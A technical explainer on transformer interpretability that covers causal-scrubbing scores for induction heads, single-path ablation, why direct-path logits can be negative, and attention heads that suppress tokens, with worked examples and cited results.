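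The choice of replacement value can determine whether a circuit appears at all. A forum post, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, describes a circuit on a synthetic induction task that appeared when the author set a head's output to zero but disappeared when the author replaced it with its average. The post did not test values from other texts. It cites a 2024 study by Li and Janson in which three common ablation methods disagreed by a factor of 3 to 10 on the sentences about names. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit mathematical formulas to data, uses only averages and values from other inputs, avoiding zeros and noise.

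### Scrubbing the induction heads

Causal scrubbing is a broader version of path patching. It also lets researchers hypothesize what each component represents, then test this by swapping in activations from any input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. For induction, the Redwood team mainly needed the simpler form, in which they used one unrelated sequence as the replacement input on every path they had hypothesized to be unimportant.

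Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Position information entered only the queries and keys. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads, and one in the first looked like a previous-token head. The team identified tokens after which induction usually helps more than word-pair statistics do, and tested at positions in web text where the current token was one of these. They didn't select positions by the next token, so a good account had to explain both when and how the heads copy.

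The loss at these positions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the team fed an unrelated sequence to the two induction heads only. Each score below is the share of that 0.053 increase that an account reversed, so a score of 35% means a loss of about 0.194.

In the textbook account, an induction head's query depends only on the embedding of the current token, its value only on the embedding of the attended token, and its key only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back. To test the claim about the key strictly, the team also took the previous-token head's attention pattern from the unrelated sequence, so that the pattern couldn't depend on the text.

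| Account | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Adds matching over three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Says what three of those heads do | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they add a predictable transformation of its embedding to the residual stream. The induction heads could have learned to read it. The first refinement therefore let every first-layer head pass on information about the current token, or about the previous token in the case of keys. The attention patterns still came from the unrelated sequence, so only the heads' average attention could help.

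The second refinement let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. An induction head can then attend more to a two-token match (X A B … X A) than to a one-token match. Three tokens was the smallest window that captured nearly all of the gain.

Three first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token, wherever they occur, caused most of the remaining shortfall. Their attention patterns vary greatly between texts, so a pattern taken from another text is a poor substitute. The third refinement left these heads and the previous-token head unchanged, and the score rose to 91%.

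The team accepted a lower score in the fourth refinement because the third shows only that four heads matter, not how they work. An account that treated every path as important would score 100% and explain nothing. The fourth refinement relies on the fact that a first-layer head copies only token embeddings, so attending to another " cat" has the same effect on its output as attending to the current one. The team split each of the three heads' outputs into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus a remainder, and took the remainder from the unrelated sequence. Doing this for the queries lowered the score by only one point. Most of the drop to 86% came from the keys, for which the team returned to the second refinement's treatment.

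The introduction to the detailed write-up gives the final score as 89%, but its main results and Redwood Research's summary of the project give 86%. The 89% comes from a fifth refinement, described in an appendix, that allows for exceptions in the previous-token head. This head often skips back past an apostrophe or the word "a", and allowing for that raised the key score from 91% to 94%.

The value claim, which concerns the route that a logit split follows, was nearly right from the start. The missing part went through virtual attention heads, many of which begin at the same token as the main term, so a path table would list them as separate rows. The query and key claims concern the attention scores, which a path table holds fixed. For any of these texts, a table would have added up exactly even though the standard explanation of the query accounted for only half of the gap. *Some common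 confusion about induction heads* points out that the two-head mechanism is only the minimal way to build an induction head, which makes the mismatch less surprising.

### The same account under a stricter score

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues retested the textbook account in a model of the same design, with two changes to the test. They used all tokens in 100,000 stretches of web text, not just those where induction tends to help. They also averaged absolute differences in loss, so that a loss that was too low on one token couldn't offset one that was too high on another.

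The whole account then explained 28.2%. Queries on their own explained 48.7%, keys about 53% and values 64.1%. The value route looks much less complete on this measure than it did under scrubbing (90%). Adding first-layer heads that read the attended token itself raised the value figure to 86.2%. With similar additions for queries and keys, the whole account reached 48.6%, and matching over three tokens raised that to 55.2%.

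To find out what was still missing, the team measured the signed change in loss on individual texts, averaged over many replacements. The patched model did worse on names that had appeared earlier, but not always. In an article that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival, the original model predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport". The patched model was less likely to repeat "Folk", so it had a lower loss on "Jazz".

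Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that one of the two induction heads also does something simpler, which they call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur and copies them regardless of what preceded them. Parroting is close to the rival mechanism of copying without matching, and this head does it alongside induction. Adding the paths that parroting needs raised the score to 73.5%.

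A comparison on two subsets of tokens supports this reading. Before the parroting paths were in the account, it left an average loss difference of 0.219 out of 0.907 unexplained where induction helps, which is a score of about 76%. On uncommon tokens that had occurred before, it left 0.777 out of 1.444, or about 46%. (The same comparison gives a baseline of 0.432 for the full dataset, whereas the main text gives 0.702. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so these figures are safer to compare with one another than with the earlier scores.)

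### Following one path alone

All of these scores are for large sets of paths. The effect of a single path is harder to isolate. The common method of replacing the message between two components changes every path that shares that connection. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, avoid this by passing only the change along the path, from one component to the next. For a path through $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ as their inputs in the original run:

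$$\Delta_a=-f_a(x_a)$$

$$\Delta_b=f_b(x_b+\Delta_a)-f_b(x_b)$$

$$\Delta_c=f_c(x_c+\Delta_b)-f_c(x_c)$$

The last change goes straight into the final residual stream, and everything off the path keeps its original value. Replacing the path's content instead of removing it starts from $\Delta_a=f_a(x'_a)-f_a(x_a)$, where $x'_a$ comes from another text.

If every component on the path is linear, as heads are under frozen attention, removing the path changes the logit by the negative of the path's term in the path expansion. With nonlinear components, the change differs from that value, and the effects of removing single paths no longer add up to the total. For example, the earlier ReLU neuron receives 3 and −2 and outputs 1. Removing the 3 lowers its output by 1, and removing the −2 raises it by 2, so the implied contributions are 1 and −2, which sum to −1 instead of 1.

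For a single path, the replacement version gives the same result as changing one copy of the input in the expanded network. It is faster, because only the components on the path have to run, and it adds an automatic search. The search starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path matters more than the partial path it extends, so the search can miss paths whose effects cancel, as the greedy search in *Observable Propagation* can.

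On the sentences about names, the search found 97.5% of the components and 47.6% of the connections in GPT-2 small's known circuit. In a closer comparison with that circuit, Brunello and colleagues kept only paths that raise the correct token's logit, and left out the known heads that lower it. *APP* warns that other automated methods may similarly omit components with negative contributions. Anyone studying suppression would have to search by the absolute size of an effect.

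The same work compares replacing paths with removing them, using a benchmark that rates how well a circuit preserves the model's performance. In GPT-2 small, replacement scored 2.24, removal 0.72, and a random circuit 0.25. In the larger Qwen-2.5, replacement scored 0.35 and removal 0.42, which Brunello and colleagues don't regard as a significant difference. The GPT-2 gap also reflects the benchmark's own use of replacement inputs and the different measure by which the replacement version ranked its paths. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In a small two-layer model with 81 paths, one can skip the search and test each path in turn.

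### What the scores can hide

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the outcome of an intervention depends on the replacement value, the measure of change and the reference texts, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state them as part of the hypothesis. A claim then covers only the stated texts and replacements, and two scores are comparable only if they share both. The 35% therefore depends on these choices as well as on the model.

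One of these choices matters especially for negative terms. Suppose the direct path adds 5 to a token's logit and a head adds −5 on the original text, while both add 0 on the replacement text.

| Paths that get the replacement text | Direct path | Head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Direct path only | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Head only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two paths pass the test for unimportance when replaced together, though each fails it alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defend this outcome, arguing that if a layer erases information that would be useless or harmful on the texts in question, an explanation can omit both the information and its erasure. That is reasonable if the goal is a short account of the output. But two paths that contribute nothing would also pass, so a passing score can't separate them from two strong paths that cancel, whereas a path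 table lists the 5 and the −5.

Errors can also cancel across examples. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* constructs a program that adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. One false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

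Averaging absolute changes removes this failure, because the average absolute change in error is 1. Another remedy, raised in the comments on that post, is to use the worst replacements the hypothesis allows. Always putting 1 in the last place would raise the average error to 3 and expose the mistake. A commenter also defended the plain average, arguing that if the aim is to explain why a model does well on average, scoring individual examples penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise.

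Cancellation can also occur within a single example, when an account leaves out suppression. In a case given by Redwood Research, other components of a model suppress a rule of thumb because it is sometimes wrong. On texts where the rule is right, the suppression only makes the prediction worse. If the rule adds 4 to the correct token's lead, another helpful path adds 1 and the suppression subtracts 1, an account that includes only the rule predicts a lead of 4. This matches the model's output, even though the account misses two of the three paths. Adding texts on which the rule is wrong would reveal the suppression, and so would the individual terms of a path split.

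A high score also does not mean that an explanation is complete. If five identical components decide an output by majority vote, any three of them reproduce it perfectly, so an explanation that omits the other two can still get a perfect score. When the test measures loss, it also does not detect paths that only shift probability from one wrong token to another.

One of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing wrote in the comments, a few months after publication, that they had been wrong to think they knew what its percentage of "loss explained" meant. They proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps with a further task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. This doubt affects comparisons between explanations less than it affects single scores. The 62% and 76% scores came from the same texts and replacements, so the increase is still evidence that the induction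 heads use tokens further back than the simple match requires.

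## What does it mean when the direct path lowers the logit of a predicted token?

The direct path carries no information about earlier tokens. When the current token is $x$, it adds the entry of $W_U W_E$ in row $t$ and column $x$ to the logit of a token $t$. Without normalisation, that entry is the same in every text, so a negative entry lowers the logit of $t$ after every occurrence of $x$. Training adjusts the entry to fit what the other paths already contribute, so a negative entry does not necessarily mean the model has learned that $t$ rarely follows $x$.

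### Three meanings of "predicted"

A "predicted token" may mean a token whose logit other paths raise, the token with the highest logit in the final output, or the correct token, meaning the one that comes next in the text. In the one-layer A B A model, these are different tokens.

| Token | Head | Direct path | Direct path, centred | Probability without direct path | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
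| A | 2 | −2 | −1.33 | 0.468 | 0.107 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.468 | 0.787 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.063 | 0.107 |

The head raises A's logit, and the direct path cancels that increase, which breaks the tie with B. This is suppression, but the negative term shows only that the two paths move A's logit in opposite directions.

The predicted token has the highest final logit, so if the direct path lowered that logit, the other paths must have outweighed it. In the earlier example, the direct path lowered " sat" by 1.0 relative to " ran", but the model still predicted " sat" because of the repetition in the text. A model can confidently predict a token that the direct path lowers, or even one that no single path ranks first. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a one-layer model that correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E".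 The direct path contributed most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicted "E" because all three paths gave it fairly high scores.

Whether the token is correct depends on the text. The direct path reduces the loss from 0.76 to 0.24 nats if A B A continues with B, but increases it to 2.24 nats if the next token is another A. The same entry applies at every A in the training data, so only its average effect on the loss could show that it is a mistake, not a large loss at one position.

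The sign of the direct path's contribution has to be read after centring or as a logit difference, because adding a constant to every entry could reverse it without changing any probability. The path's raw entry for B is 0, yet removing the path cuts B's probability from 0.787 to 0.468. The centred value of 0.67 shows that the path helps B, as does the logit difference of −2 (A minus B).

### Why the direct path holds a residual

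A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a bigram table lists how often each token follows any given token. A model with no layers can at best reproduce this table. Its best column for $x$ contains the log of how often each token follows $x$, plus any constant.

Elhage and colleagues note that $W_U W_E$ won't match the bigram table in larger models, because other terms predict part of that table. They describe the direct path's contents as a kind of "residual". In their models, it often seems to cover token pairs that general grammatical rules don't explain.

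The gradient of the loss explains why. What follows is a derivation, not a measurement. Suppose training could set every entry of $D = W_U W_E$ freely while the other paths stayed fixed. At a position where the next token is $y$, the loss is $-\ln p_y$, and its derivative with respect to the logit of $t$ is $p_t - 1$ if $y=t$ and $p_t$ otherwise. The entry $D_{tx}$ adds to that logit wherever $x$ is the current token, and nowhere else. Averaging over the training data gives

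$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_{tx}} = P(x)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[\,p_t \mid x\,]-f(t\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of positions where $x$ is the current token, $\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid x]$ is the average probability that the whole model assigns to $t$ at those positions, and $f(t\mid x)$ is the fraction of them where $t$ comes next. The gradient is zero when the average predicted probability equals this fraction. If the model over-predicts $t$ after $x$, the gradient is positive and training lowers the entry. The loss is convex in these entries, so the point where all the gradients are zero is the minimum, and it is unique apart from a constant added to a whole column.

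The condition concerns the probability from the whole model, including the heads, so the best entry depends on what the heads do as well as on the frequency. Suppose that every A in the training data occurs in a context like A B A, where the head adds 2 to the logits of A and B, and that the direct path's entries for B and C stay at 0. The best entry for A is then as follows.

| How often A follows A | Best entry for A |
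|---|---|
| 5% | −2.82 |
| 10.7% | −2.00 |
| 25% | −0.97 |
| 40% | −0.28 |
| 46.8% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.53 |

The direct path's entry of −2 in the example is optimal if A follows A about 10.7% of the time. If A followed A 40% of the time, it would be more common than the average of the three tokens, but its best entry would still be negative because the head alone would give A a probability of 46.8%.

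The subtraction is easiest to see when the final probabilities exactly match the bigram table, in which A is followed by A 10.7% of the time, by B 78.7% and by C 10.7% (rounded). All rows are centred.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the bigram frequency | −0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| Head | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| Direct path | −1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The direct path's row equals the first row minus the second. A and C follow A equally often, yet the direct path lowers A's logit and raises C's. A reader who read the direct path's entries as bigram statistics would conclude that C follows A about seven times as often as A does ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). A negative entry can mean that the heads have made the token too likely, rather than that the model has learned that the token is unlikely.

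When contexts vary more, the subtraction is no longer exact, because the condition averages probabilities rather than logits. Normalisation also changes the condition slightly, because the direct path's contribution becomes the entry divided by the scale at that position. Positions with a small scale therefore count for more in the average.

### Why trained entries depart from the derivation

Training can't set the entries of $W_U W_E$ one at a time. The rank of the matrix is at most the length of the residual stream, which is 768 in the typical model of Elhage and colleagues. Let $g_x$ be the vector of mismatches after $x$, with one number, $\mathbb{E}[p_t\mid x]-f(t\mid x)$, for each token. If the embedding of $x$ served only the direct path, training would stop changing it when

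$$W_U^T\, g_x = 0$$

This imposes 768 conditions on 50,000 mismatches, so many mismatches can remain, provided they cancel along every direction of the residual stream. Lowering one token's logit after $x$ also tends to lower the logits of tokens with similar unembedding rows, whether or not the heads over-predict them. In practice, the embedding also feeds every later layer, which constrains it further.

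Turner, Wu and Batson found a direct-path entry far from the value it would take if it could be adjusted freely. Their model has no normalisation or biases, and it compresses a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens into a residual stream of 256 numbers, so the entries can't all be set independently. In the column for "IN", the largest direct-path entry belongs to "utions". That pair never occurs in the training data, so training would lower a freely adjustable entry without limit. The trained entry is instead large and positive, but other paths lower the logit of "utions" enough that it seldom affects the prediction. When they do, the probability of "utions" is close to zero, and so is the gradient that would correct the entry. Some negative entries are presumably also by-products of this compression.

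The same model contains a clearer case of a useful negative weight, although its target is an MLP feature rather than a logit. The researchers had replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, and one of its features responds to newlines in blocks of declarations in program code. Attention gives this feature similar input at newlines and at other whitespace tokens. However, the other whitespace tokens have strong negative direct weights from their embeddings to the feature, so attention would have to supply much more input to activate it there. These negative weights offset attention's input at the wrong tokens, as the −2 does in the A B A model. This is a measured example, but it doesn't show how common such offsetting is among direct-path entries to the logits.

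Many models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so that $W_U = W_E^T$. Without normalisation, a token's entry for itself is then the squared length of its embedding, which can't be negative. The −2 for A after A would be impossible, and some other path would have to prevent immediate repetition. *Bigram 2*, a post on a researcher's blog, describes a model with tied weights and nothing between them that failed to learn a simple bigram task and most likely repeated the current token. The model learned the task once it had a linear layer between the embedding and unembedding, and that layer's learned matrix had negative eigenvalues. When weights are tied, a positive entry for a token after itself is weak evidence of how often the token repeats.

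### Other routes that carry bigram information

The direct path is one of several routes that depend on the current token alone. A head that attends partly to its own position, as in the A B A model, carries information about the current token, and an MLP layer reads the current token's embedding. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies bilinear layers, which are MLP layers that multiply pairs of inputs, and finds that the current token's interaction with itself contributes to the bigram predictions. In a one-layer model without normalisation, this contribution can be added to the direct path's. The contribution mattered a good deal for the token "pre", which has several sensible continuations, including "cisely", "pare" and "fer".

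In trained models with MLP layers, these other routes may account for most of the bigram prediction. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looks for the parameters that language models use for bigram predictions by learning which weights to keep. Keeping only the embeddings, the unembedding and the layer normalisation did not produce predictions that correlated strongly with bigram frequencies. This agrees with the claim that the direct path alone is not a bigram table. It doesn't show that the direct path offsets over-prediction by heads, because the correlation would also be low if the MLP layers produced the bigram predictions and the direct path contributed little.

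*Copy Suppression* (2023) makes a related adjustment when analyzing the weights of an attention head that suppresses tokens other components predict. It replaces the embedding with the first MLP layer's output on that embedding, and treats this as the model's "effective" embedding. Anyone comparing a larger model with the bigram table should consider doing the same, or at least list every term that depends only on the current token, because a negative direct-path entry may be offsetting an MLP layer rather than a head.

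### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a model has a negative entry for $t$ after $x$, relative to a rival token $s$. Two explanations give different expectations.

| Test | $t$ is rare after $x$ | A head over-predicts $t$ after $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the bigram table | Entry agrees with the frequencies | Entry is lower than the frequencies justify |
| Remove the head's contribution | Average probability of $t$ stays near its frequency | Average probability falls below it |
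| Look where the head adds little | Model predicts $t$ about as often as it occurs | Model under-predicts $t$ |
| Follow the entry through training | It falls early, as the model learns bigrams | It falls after the head starts to raise $t$ |

Both explanations can be partly true of the same entry. In the A B A model, A follows A less often than B does, and the head also over-predicts A.

**The bigram table.** Counting pairs in the training data gives the frequencies, and the comparison is between

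$$D_{tx}-D_{sx}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{f(t\mid x)}{f(s\mid x)}$$

Using two tokens removes the arbitrary constant in each column. It also avoids averaging the logarithms of frequencies over the whole vocabulary, which is impossible when some pairs never occur. For A and C after A, the left side is −2 and the right side is 0. The head accounts for this gap of −2 because it raises the logit of A by 2 and doesn't change the logit of C. For A and B, both sides are −2, so there is no gap, because the head raises both logits equally. The choice of rival token therefore determines which over-prediction the test can detect. For rare pairs, the logarithm of a frequency based on two or three occurrences is unreliable.

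A second comparison uses only the model's output. If the average probability the model gives $t$ after $x$ differs from how often $t$ follows $x$, the condition from the derivation has failed for that entry. If the two agree, the condition holds, but something other than the direct path may be responsible for the agreement.

Without the head, the A B A model gives A a probability of 6.3%, well below its frequency of 10.7%, because the direct path's −2 no longer has the head's contribution to offset. If the entry reflected only the rarity of A, removing the head would have left A's probability about right. Removing only the head's direct contribution is best, so that later layers don't respond to the change and confuse the result.

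Setting the head's contribution to zero suits this test, though it is a poor choice for many others. The direct path may be offsetting something the head adds in every text, and replacing the head's output with its average would keep that constant part. A stronger test is to retrain $W_U W_E$ with the head removed. In the A B A model, the entry for A should then rise until it equals the entry for C.

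**Contexts where the head adds little.** The direct path can't adapt to the context, so it can offset a head only on average. Suppose the head adds 2 to the logits of A and B at half of the positions where A is the current token and adds nothing at the other half, and A comes next 10.7% of the time in both halves. If the direct path's other two entries are 0, its best entry for A is about −1.75. The model then gives A a probability of 13.3% where the head is active, which is too high, and 8.0% where it isn't, which is too low, although the average is correct.

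That pattern is hard to explain as a simple bigram statistic, and finding it requires no changes to the model. An induction head is convenient for sorting the positions into two groups, because it adds almost nothing when there is no earlier match. The true frequency of $t$ may differ between the groups, so the model's probability has to be compared with the frequency in each group separately. A model with more layers might correct the error in each group by other means, so the absence of the pattern is weaker evidence than its presence.

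**Training.** If the entry offsets a head, it should start to fall only after the head has begun to raise the token. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) supplies a measure that suits this test, a bigram score that compares a model's predictions with the bigram table:

$$B = -\sum_t f(t\mid x)\,\ln p(t\mid x)$$

The study averages this score over 5,000 fixed positions and tracks it as a language model trains. The lowest possible score is the entropy of the bigram distribution. The score was designed for the whole model, but one could also compute it from the direct path's logits alone. In the A B A example, a model with no layers would reach the minimum of 0.67 nats. After a head is added and the direct path adjusts to it, the direct path alone scores 0.97, although the whole model still scores 0.67. If the direct path's score rose in this way while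 a head developed, that would support the residual account. Training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the head removed, would show whether the head caused the rise.

### What training runs have shown

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared the predictions of several language models during training with word and bigram frequencies. The predictions first moved towards the frequencies of single tokens, then towards bigram frequencies, and later away from both as the models learned to use more context. Transformers and older recurrent models went through the same stages. This makes it plausible that the direct path learns bigrams before the heads take over part of the prediction, but the study measured only whole models, so it can't establish what the direct path did.

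The closest published measurement comes from a much larger model, OLMo-7B. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extracted bigram scores from its checkpoints over 555,000 training steps. The bigram paths include the direct path and routes through one MLP layer, but not attention. The scores for every pair of tokens are computed from the model's parameters, without any input text.

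The score for "at" followed by "least" first rose very high and then fell. The frequency of that pair in the training data presumably stayed much the same, so we would expect this fall if other paths had started to predict "least", leaving less for the bigram paths to contribute. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest another cause, that the model had by then been trained on more of the tokens that can follow "at". An early overshoot followed by a correction would produce the same pattern. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring how much the attention heads added to the logit of "least" after "at" at each checkpoint.

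Other pairs behaved differently. The score for the HTML code "&amp", whose first part has essentially one continuation, rose gradually and then levelled off. The score for "make sure" was still rising at the end of training. Scores for meaningless pairs such as "ICU" followed by "irling", which were high only because of the random starting weights, fell early and never recovered. Such a fall has nothing to do with heads or with bigram frequencies the model had learned earlier.

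The probability that the bigram paths as a whole gave to the 1,000 most common bigrams moved gradually closer to the figures from real text, even while the model's loss was barely improving. If offsetting the heads were the main influence on these paths, we might expect the probability to move away from those figures, at least for pairs that the heads predict well. The residual account may therefore describe particular entries better than the whole matrix. Its explanation of negative logit entries still rests mainly on the derivation.

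## Why do some attention heads push down tokens that other parts predict?

An attention head can lower a token's logit in one text but not in another because its contribution depends on where it attends, while the direct path makes the same correction after every occurrence of a token. Researchers have found heads that suppress tokens this way in models with as few as one layer and as many as 36. Some of these heads follow a rule about the input, and some respond to what earlier layers have already predicted. Others only remove an earlier head's output, which looks like suppression in an attribution table but has little to do with the prediction.

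### Two heads and two names

The smallest case is a model with one attention layer and two heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained it to output the name that appears only once, such as John for "John Mary Mary" and Mary for "John Mary John". Each input has a start token, three names and a token that marks where the answer goes. Six names give 60 possible inputs, all of which were in every training batch. The residual stream has eight dimensions. Because the model has no MLP layers or normalisation, its logits can be split exactly into contributions from each path once the attention patterns are held fixed.

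A model with no layers gave each of the six names a probability of about 17%. A model with one head gave about 50% to each of the two names in the input. That head attended roughly equally to both names, and each name raised its own logit and slightly lowered the others. Adhikari concludes that a single head can't both find the right name and copy it.

Simple arithmetic shows the limitation of a single head. Suppose its attention to the three names is $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, regardless of which names they are, and it changes each name's logit by $c$ times its attention to that name.

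| Input | Logit of the single name | Logit of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | $c\,a_1$ | $c\,(a_2+a_3)$ |
| John Mary John | $c\,a_2$ | $c\,(a_1+a_3)$ |

If $c$ is positive, the right answers require $a_1 > a_2 + a_3$ and $a_2 > a_1 + a_3$, which can't both hold. If $c$ is negative, the single name has a higher logit than the repeated one, but it can't exceed the four names absent from the input, whose logits stay at 0. With two heads, one can raise the first two names equally while the other lowers the third, which leaves the single name with the highest logit.

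The trained two-head model reached perfect accuracy, and its heads split the task in a similar way. The first head attends to the first two names. Adhikari compared each head's output with the sum and the difference of the two names' directions. The first head's output pointed mostly along the sum, and the second head's mostly along the difference, the right name minus the repeated one. If each head wrote exactly 3 units in its direction, the right name would get 3 + 3 = 6 and the repeated name 3 − 3 = 0.

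The usual measure for this task is the logit difference between the two names. In this idealised version, only the second head contributes to that difference. When the comparison is with an absent name instead, each head contributes 3. A researcher who used only the usual measure would conclude that the first head did nothing.

The actual division between the two heads is less clean. Adhikari calls the analysis "not foolproof" because the second head also writes partly along the right name and partly along the sum. Half of the eigenvalues of the second head's OV circuit are positive and the other half are complex with negative real parts, so it is not simply a copying head with its sign reversed. When Adhikari trained the same architecture without position embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70% and the two heads had similar attention patterns.

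Adhikari reports that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated, but in a one-layer model this can only be true on average. The score of each position depends on its own token and position, so the third name can't change the ratio of attention between the first two. The averages can still differ between the two kinds of input, because the third name is always a copy of one of the others and takes attention from both.

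### Heads that enforce the rules of Sudoku

A head can also lower tokens that are wrong under the rules of a task. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each of the model's 729 main tokens represents placing one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5% of the held-out puzzles.

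Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three. Kniazev and Fijalkow used direct logit attribution to measure what these heads add to the logits. One head attends to three neighbouring columns. If a digit is already in one of those columns, the head lowers the logits for placing it anywhere in that column and slightly raises them for the other two. If the digit is absent from the column, the head raises the digit's logits there.

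To check the attribution, they replaced the output of each of three such heads at the end of the puzzle's clues with that head's average output over 1,280 puzzles. They measured the logits of illegal placements, meaning digits that the row, column or box already contained. As a control, they looked at a region of the same type that the head doesn't specialise in.

| Head's region | Change in illegal logits, own region | Change in illegal logits, control region |
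|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

A uniform shift in all the raw logits wouldn't affect any probability, but it would appear in both columns of the table. The difference between the columns is evidence that each head lowers the logits of illegal placements in its own region. These are total effects, which may differ from the direct contributions because later layers could respond to the replacement.

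The last MLP layer provides a reason for the heads to lower the logits of placements that are already illegal. It contains 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. Each neuron adds about 3.0 to the logits of all nine digits in that cell. By that stage the right digit already ranks first within its cell in 98.8% of cases, so the equal boost preserves its lead. Without the earlier suppression, the same boost would raise illegal placements along with legal ones. How the heads come to attend to their regions remains unexplained, since Kniazev and Fijalkow mainly analysed what the heads write.

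### Heads that lower the right answer

The heads that first drew attention to suppression seemed to lower the right answer, which is harder to explain than lowering an illegal move. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model should supply the name that isn't repeated, and it usually does. Across 100,000 examples, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's.

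Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits and found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. They also found two "negative name mover" heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from 0), which lower the logits of the names they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of these two heads' OV circuits, the input name had one of the five highest logits in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

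Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge against mistakes. This is plausible given the shape of the loss. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats if that token is right. If another token is right and its probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, the loss rises by 2.3 nats. But in sentences built so that the obvious name is always correct, hedging can only increase the loss. Any benefit would appear only in text where the obvious prediction is sometimes wrong.

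### How copy suppression works

*Copy Suppression* examines L10H7 on OpenWebText, a replication of GPT-2's training data. Take the prompt "All's fair in love and", where the right next word is "war":

1. Earlier layers raise the logit of " love", because it has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" to the earlier " love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of " love", which leaves more probability for " war".

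The researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of the head's reduction in loss. All three steps were visible in 80% of the sample: a token from the text was among the top ten predictions before the head ran, the head gave that token one of its two largest attention weights, and the token was among the ten that the head lowered most.

The third step belongs to the OV circuit, with the first MLP layer's output again serving as the effective embedding:

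$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended only to that token. In real text, the figure was 78.2% in cases where the head gave a source token more than 10% of its attention. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which are poor candidates for copying anyway because seeing one "the" barely helps predict whether another will follow.

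For the second step, the query has to contain a prediction. When earlier layers raise a token's logit, they write partly along that token's row of $W_U$, so the researchers used those rows as queries:

$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row of this matrix belongs to a predicted token and each column to a source token. The largest entry in a row was on the diagonal for 95.7% of tokens, so predicting " love" makes the head attend more to " love". Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, this result could also mean that the head merely matches each token with earlier copies of itself. But using the effective embeddings on the query side as well made the match much weaker, so L10H7 responds more to the token the model is about to predict than to the one it has just read.

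### How much of the head this explains

These matrices describe idealised inputs. To estimate how much of the head's behaviour on real text they account for, the researchers stripped its output down to copy suppression. They kept only what came from the 5% of source tokens that the earlier layers predicted most strongly, and from each of these only the part that lowers the source token's own logit. Everything else was an average. They then measured how far the model's output distribution $\pi$ moved:

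$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\sum_t \pi_t \ln\frac{\pi_t}{\pi'_t},\qquad \text{share explained}=1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{stripped}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

The share explained was 76.9%, measured against the effect of replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average. The share rose to 88.1% in the 1% of predictions where removing the head changed the output most.

Other measures give different figures. The stripped-down head preserved 82% of the average loss reduction, but only 45% when the researchers averaged absolute changes in loss, partly because the head raised the loss almost as often as it lowered it. The same kinds of filter also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although L10H7 scored highest. The test is therefore less specific to copy suppression than the 76.9% figure suggests.

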